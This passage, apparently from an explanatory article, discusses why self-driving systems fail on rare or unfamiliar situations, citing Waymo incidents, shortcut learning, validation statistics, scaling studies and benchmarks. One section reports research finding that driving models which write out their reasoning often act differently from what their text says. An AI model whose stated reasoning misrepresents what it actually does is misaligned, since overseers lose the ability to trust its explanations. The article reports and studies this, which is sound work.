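| Sensor limit | a camera loses distant cars in fog | no |
| Out-of-date map | the stored 55 mph limit in the Philadelphia work zone | no |
| Wrong judgement of a hazard the car detected | a Waymo slowed for floodwater, then drove in | sometimes |
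| Learned model outside its training data | a Waymo mispredicted the path of a pickup towed backwards | probably |

One way to tell these apart is to ask whether the failure would still happen if the situation had been common during development. Ford's cruise control would still ignore a stopped car at 70 mph, because Ford chose that rule. Fog would still hide the road ahead from a camera. But a network whose training data included thousands of pickups towed backwards would probably have predicted the path of the one in Phoenix.

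A car can misjudge a situation because its engineers made a mistake or because it lacks relevant experience. If engineers set the penalty for driving into deep water too low, every flood on a fast road exposes the same mistake, however familiar floods are. If the car learned its response from shallow puddles, it has no experience of deep water. Waymo's filings for the flood and construction-zone recalls don't give enough detail to tell which applied.

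### Distribution shift and the long tail

Engineers train a network on recorded examples, then measure its errors on other examples from the same collection. That error rate predicts performance on the road only if the car meets a similar mix of situations there. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the system meets in use. Some shifts only change how often a situation occurs. Heavy rain, for example, becomes more common when a service expands from Phoenix to Atlanta. Other shifts introduce situations that the training data lacked, and the error rate doesn't measure how the system handles those.

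The long tail is the very many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. Suppose there are 10,000 such kinds, and a car meets each one once in 100 million miles. It then meets one or another of them every 10,000 miles. If engineers fix 100 of the kinds completely, 99% of the problem remains. A fleet that drives 100 million miles will, by chance, not have met about 37% of the kinds even once. (These numbers are invented, and a real tail has no fixed number of kinds.)

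*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is a Waymo dataset of rare driving scenes. An automatic search of 6,391,012 miles of driving logs picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly one mile in every 3,100 searched. The scenes fall into 11 broad categories, including construction, debris and special vehicles, and each category contains many different scenes. Even a very large collection of ordinary driving therefore holds few examples of any one kind of rare scene.

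### Learning the wrong cue

A network trained to imitate human drivers can learn to rely on a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't the reason that answer is right. This is called shortcut learning. Causal confusion is a form of it in which the network treats a sign or result of the driver's decision as the cause of that decision.

Suppose a car records ten frames a second while its driver waits 30 seconds at a red light. In 299 of the 300 frames, the right action is to stay still. A network that learns "if the car is stationary, keep it stationary" is right in 99.7% of these frames without using the traffic light. On the road, that network may stop and never start again. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) calls this the inertia problem and attributes it to the correlation between low speed and no acceleration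 in the training data. To an observer, a car with this problem would look the same as one waiting cautiously behind a parked van.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) explains how a dashboard brake light can cause the same confusion. The light is on whenever the recorded driver is braking, so the network can learn to brake in response to the light. More information can therefore make driving worse. Networks that also receive the car's recent movements have often driven worse than networks without them, because a driver's recent actions are usually the best guide to the next one. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes one remedy, which is to train the network to predict the car's speed as well. That deals with one known shortcut, but engineers have to find the others before they can fix them.

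To look for shortcuts in learned driving models, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator for *Fail2Drive*. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a familiar scenario and the other an altered version, such as an unusual obstacle or a car parked at an odd angle. The success rates of the seven models tested were on average 22.8% lower on the altered routes.

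The table gives some of the largest drops. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine the driving score with the success rate.

| Altered scene | Model | Familiar version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks without cones, warning sign still in place | PlanT 2.0 | 100 | 0 |
| Roadworks without the main warning sign | TransFuser++ | 33 | 0 |
| Pedestrians walking along the lane | SimLingo | 98 | 20 |
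| A wall across the road, usually with a picture of a road on it | the four best models | about 100 | 0 |

PlanT 2.0 and TransFuser++ had learned which objects call for a lane change, but not that a car needs free space ahead of it. PlanT 2.0 had apparently learned to go round cones, and it also swerved for a mailbox on the centre line that wasn't in its way. Poor sensors can't explain its failures, because the simulator gives it the exact position of every object. TransFuser++ hit obstacles that its lidar data clearly showed.

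They did better when they only had to slow down for something that looked different, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. In those cases the average score fell by only about 7%. A rule-based planner succeeded on 95% of the altered routes, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it to handle them, so its result isn't evidence of generalisation. CARLA's graphics are crude, and these percentages don't apply to cars on the road.

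### Why a confident answer can be wrong

It would help if a network's confidence fell whenever it met something new, but often it doesn't. Suppose a network gives each scene a score s, which is positive if the lane looks open and negative if it looks closed. It converts the score into a probability that the lane is open:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

If scores in the training data run from −4 to 4, the network gives no training scene more than a 98% probability of being "open". An unfamiliar scene may contain an unusual amount of one feature that normally goes with open lanes, such as smooth grey surface, and score 10. Its probability of being "open" is then 99.995%, higher than that of any training scene. The formula measures how far a scene lies from the boundary between "open" and "closed", and it has no third output for scenes unlike either.

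Out-of-distribution detection separately checks whether an input resembles the training data. A common method compares the network's internal description of a scene with its descriptions of the training examples, and raises an alarm if even the nearest ones are far away. Another method trains several networks from different random starting points. Their outputs are usually similar on familiar scenes, so large differences suggest an unfamiliar one.

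Both methods can miss the cases that matter. A network that has never learned to represent water depth will represent a deep flood and a wet road almost identically. Several networks trained on the same recordings can learn the same shortcut and give the same wrong answer. A road closure can also consist entirely of familiar things, such as cones, a lane and a lorry, in an arrangement that wasn't in the training data.

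False alarms are a problem too, because most unfamiliar objects and scenes are harmless. A system that checks ten frames a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly flags one frame in 1,000, it raises 36 false alarms an hour. Requiring ten flagged frames in a row removes brief errors, but the system can still flag an odd billboard in all ten. The requirement also adds a delay of about a second, in which a car at 70 mph travels 31 metres.

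A detector must also be able to trigger a safe response. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in their templates for arguing that autonomous systems are safe, put a monitor outside the learned component. The monitor checks the environment and the system's health and behaviour, and it includes recovery actions. This separation is sensible because a fault in the learned component doesn't automatically disable the monitor. But it wouldn't have helped the Waymo in San Antonio if the car had detected the water and misjudged the risk.

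### How many miles it takes to show that a fix works

Even if a fix appears to work, ordinary driving takes a very long time to confirm it. Let r be the chance of a failure in each mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)^n, or approximately e^(−rn). The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce that record only 5% of the time:

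e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3

After n miles with no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It applies to encounters as well as miles, provided they are independent and conditions don't change.

A car might meet a hazard such as an unlit lorry lying across a freeway once in a million miles. To show that the car fails in no more than one such encounter in 100, a company would need 300 encounters without a failure. That would take about 300 million miles, or nearly six years for a fleet that drives a million miles a week. A single failure would raise the number needed to about 474. A software update changes the system, so strictly the count should start again after each one.

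Waymo's cars would have met a hazard that occurs once every million miles about 57 times in their 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Even if they had handled it safely every time, their true failure rate on that hazard could still be as high as about 5%.

Simulation and staged tests avoid the wait for encounters on the road. A test team that stages 15 encounters a day reaches 300 in 20 working days, and a simulator can run them overnight. But 300 runs at the same dummy on the same dry track bound the failure rate only for that dummy and track. Engineers have to vary the object's shape, angle and lighting, and when it comes into view, and they have to guess which variations matter. A simulator also can't reproduce a sensor fault that its designers don't know about. Real driving is still the only way to discover kinds of hazard that nobody thought to stage.

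### How far each kind of fix carries

| Fix | What it changes | How far it should carry | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geofencing | where or when the car drives | to every hazard in the excluded area, even unknown ones | gives no protection elsewhere |
| Map edit | stored information about one place | to that place, until it changes again | somebody has to find every such place |
| Rule | the response to a defined condition | to every case in which the car recognises that condition | can conflict with other rules |
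| Retraining | a network's response to many kinds of scene | possibly to many new cases, but only tests can show which | can make other cases worse |

Geofencing is the most predictable fix because it doesn't depend on the car recognizing a hazard. When Waymo suspended freeway trips, its cars avoided every kind of freeway closure, including kinds the software had never encountered. The suspension didn't help the cars handle roadworks on city streets. Limits based on weather are less predictable, as the Atlanta flood showed.

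A rule applies to more situations than a map edit does, but these can include situations its designers didn't intend. Waymo's rule about not obstructing priority vehicles made sense for fire engines, but it also led cars to drive past school buses that were loading children.

The effects of retraining are the hardest to predict. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) examines them using ordinary turns at junctions. Its benchmark contains 269 turns from three simulators, AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM, which reconstruct scenes from real driving data. In a test that scores one four-second plan at a time, leading models came close to human drivers. When the same models had to drive the turns themselves, none passed more than 68% of them in any simulator. Turning the car by only 4° at the entrance to the junction made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed.

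Gao and colleagues then retrained an open-source lane-keeping model in stages:

1. The original model passed 19% of the turns in AlpaSim.
2. After training on recorded human driving, it passed 51%.
3. Next, the model drove by itself in AlpaSim. The researchers labelled each position it reached with a path back to the human driver's line, and trained on those examples. It then passed 76%.
4. Finally, they pushed the car off its line at junctions and trained the model to recover.

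The gains from the first three stages carried over to simulators that the researchers hadn't used for training. The pass rate rose from 11% to 56% in Odyssey and from 3% to 47% in HUGSIM. After the last stage, the model recovered from 23 of the 27 pushes, compared with 14 for a version trained equally long without the new examples. But the last stage didn't improve ordinary turns in any of the three simulators, and in HUGSIM the model's pass rate was 17 percentage points lower than the comparison version's.

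The extra training had taught the model a new shortcut, which was to rely more on the planned route it received as an input. In Odyssey, that route can be metres away from the lane at corners. Of 12 Odyssey turns that the model had previously driven well, it passed 2 with the usual route and 11 with an accurate one. The experiment used one small model, and the researchers ran most versions of the last stage only once. Still, it shows that a fix can pass a test of the fault it targets without improving the driving that the fault was supposed to explain.

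### Will more data and larger models be enough?

Some researchers expect these gaps to close as companies train larger end-to-end networks on more driving data. They also expect world models to help by predicting how a scene will develop, and language models to help by adding knowledge from outside driving. A system that has learned from text that floods sweep cars away might not need driving data that shows it. Other researchers expect new rare cases to keep appearing however many engineers fix. Gerstenecker and colleagues say that testing can never, by definition, fully resolve the long tail of rare cases.

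Waymo's own research gives the first group its best evidence. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained models of increasing size on 447,000 hours of human driving. When the models drove in simulation, failures fell steadily with the computing power C used for training:

failures = a × C^b + K

Because b is negative, the first term shrinks towards zero as computing increases, but the constant K remains. The study counted a scenario as a failure if the model caused a collision or travelled much further or much less far than the human driver, so some of the improvement may be in driving style. The models received lists of road users and lanes, not camera images, so the result doesn't show that scale helps a car recognise a strange obstacle.

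Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a study by the chipmaker NVIDIA, did use camera images, with between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. They measured how far the predicted position three seconds ahead was from the true one. With the largest error set to 1 and h as the hours of training data, their fitted curve is:

error = 0.543 + 1.358 × h^(−0.396)

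With 8,192 hours of data, the error is about 0.58. Naumann and colleagues estimate that reducing it by another 5% would take about 273,000 more hours. Even unlimited data would reduce it by only about 7%, because their curve levels off at a constant error. A larger network needed only about 3,000 hours to match the smaller one's best result, so part of the limit came from the smaller network's size.

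In simulation, training these models on more than 256 hours of data did not improve their driving. They still left the road about once per kilometre in two highway scenarios with little traffic. But the larger of the two networks had only 31.5 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and used no history of the scene. The plateau may therefore not apply to the much larger models of 2026.

World models have more to learn from because they are trained to predict every frame of video. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) argues that this makes additional data more useful. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) reports that a 9-billion-parameter model's performance at generating driving video was within 3.6% of a forecast based on models at most an eighth of its size. But a model can generate convincing video of ordinary traffic without having learned much about closed ramps.

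The choice of data may matter as much as the amount. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an earlier study in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on front-camera videos of rare events, combined with artificial views generated for five more cameras. The model's collision rate in simulated rare scenarios fell from 58.8% to zero. Most of that gain came from 10,000 randomly chosen training examples, which alone cut the rate to 11.1%. The percentages imply only about 18 test scenarios, and by the rule of three, no collisions in 18 scenarios is compatible with a true collision rate of about 17%.

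### Scores on rare scenes

On WOD-E2E, Waymo's benchmark of rare scenes, people rate three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10. A plan that stays close to one of them gets that path's score, and a plan far from all of them gets 4. The highest score among the 2025 entries that Xu and colleagues describe was 7.99. By October 2026 the best published result was only slightly higher, at 8.14, according to *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026). The scale is easy to misread because even a plan that turns the wrong way gets 4. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) found a plan that headed for the edge of the road and still scored 10, because the score depends mainly on distance from a rated path.

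*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a different collection of rare scenes, including closures, crashes and bad weather. A score of 10 means driving like an expert, 7 means taking the right path at the wrong speed, and 4 means taking a reasonable path that ignores the instruction. The best model, Alpamayo 2, which writes out its reasoning before it acts, scored 5.06. Older end-to-end models without written reasoning scored 3.3 to 3.5.

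The written reasoning may not be what made the difference. In 50% to 97% of scenes, depending on the model, at least one action in the text didn't match what the model then did. Hiding Alpamayo 2's reasoning from the part that plans the path only changed its score from 5.06 to 5.10. For most models, the written plan was better than the one the model carried out, so developers could improve the driving if they can get models to follow their written plans. Until then, a sensible explanation is weak evidence that the car will drive well.

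The next table includes NavSafe-∞, a set of 280 simulated safety scenarios. Gao and colleagues report the best result on it, and some models score much lower. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) describes a method that raised one model's success rate only from 29.4% to 31.1%.

| Benchmark | Best learned model | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| WOD-E2E, rare scenes | 8.14 out of 10 | 7.99 for an earlier entry, from 2025 |
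| KITScenes LongTail, from Wagner and colleagues | 5.06 out of 10 | 10 for expert driving |
| NavSafe-∞, safety scenarios | 62% success | 81% for a rule-based planner |
| Fail2Drive, altered scenes | 61% success | 79% for the same model on familiar scenes |
| LaWanle, ordinary turns in AlpaSim | 76% passed | 100% for the recorded human drives |

Some scores are a poor measure of how well a model perceives its surroundings. In *Driving on Memory* (2026), a planner that used a stored memory and no cameras scored 32.2% on HUGSIM, while a similar planner with cameras scored 36.4%. Models can also become specialised in the tests their developers use. In the LaWanle experiments, five models passed an average of 64% of turns in the simulator their developers had used, but 36% in the other two.

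Larger models and better training data improve driving on average, and the gains from closed-loop training have carried over to unfamiliar simulators. But none of these studies shows that scale removes a particular rare failure, such as driving into a coned-off lane. For now, it is safer to assume that new cases of that kind will keep appearing.

### New cities and everyday mistakes

Waymo's expansion is the best real evidence that self-driving ability generalises. With the help of detailed maps, its handling of ordinary streets clearly carries over across its 14 US cities. But its weaknesses carried over too. Cars entered closed freeway lanes in both Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, and got stuck in floodwater in Texas and Georgia. The number of cities may also overstate how well the system generalises, because a company chooses where to launch and can avoid places where its tests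 went badly.

Tesla's supervised FSD faced a larger change in Australia. Zheng (2026), in *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days*, argues that most of the problems the University of Queensland team recorded arose in everyday situations, not rare edge cases. The car weaved almost every time it approached one small bridge. Drivers had to step in more than 90% of the time where speed limits applied only at certain times, such as in school zones. The car also had trouble with roundabouts and merging lanes, and the team never completed a trip without intervening.

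These results weaken the idea that ordinary driving is solved and only rare cases remain, but they don't show that rare cases matter less. One car driven for 100 days will almost never meet a hazard that occurs once in a million miles, so most of the problems recorded would be common ones anyway. Which situations are common also depends on the place. Complex roundabouts are routine in Queensland but may be uncommon in Tesla's training data, which would make them a case of distribution shift.

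Zheng wants governments to repeat speed signs, repaint lane markings and make junctions less ambiguous. Such changes should help with faults that recur at the same bridge or school every day, and would also help human drivers. They would help much less with an overturned lorry or a road that has just flooded.
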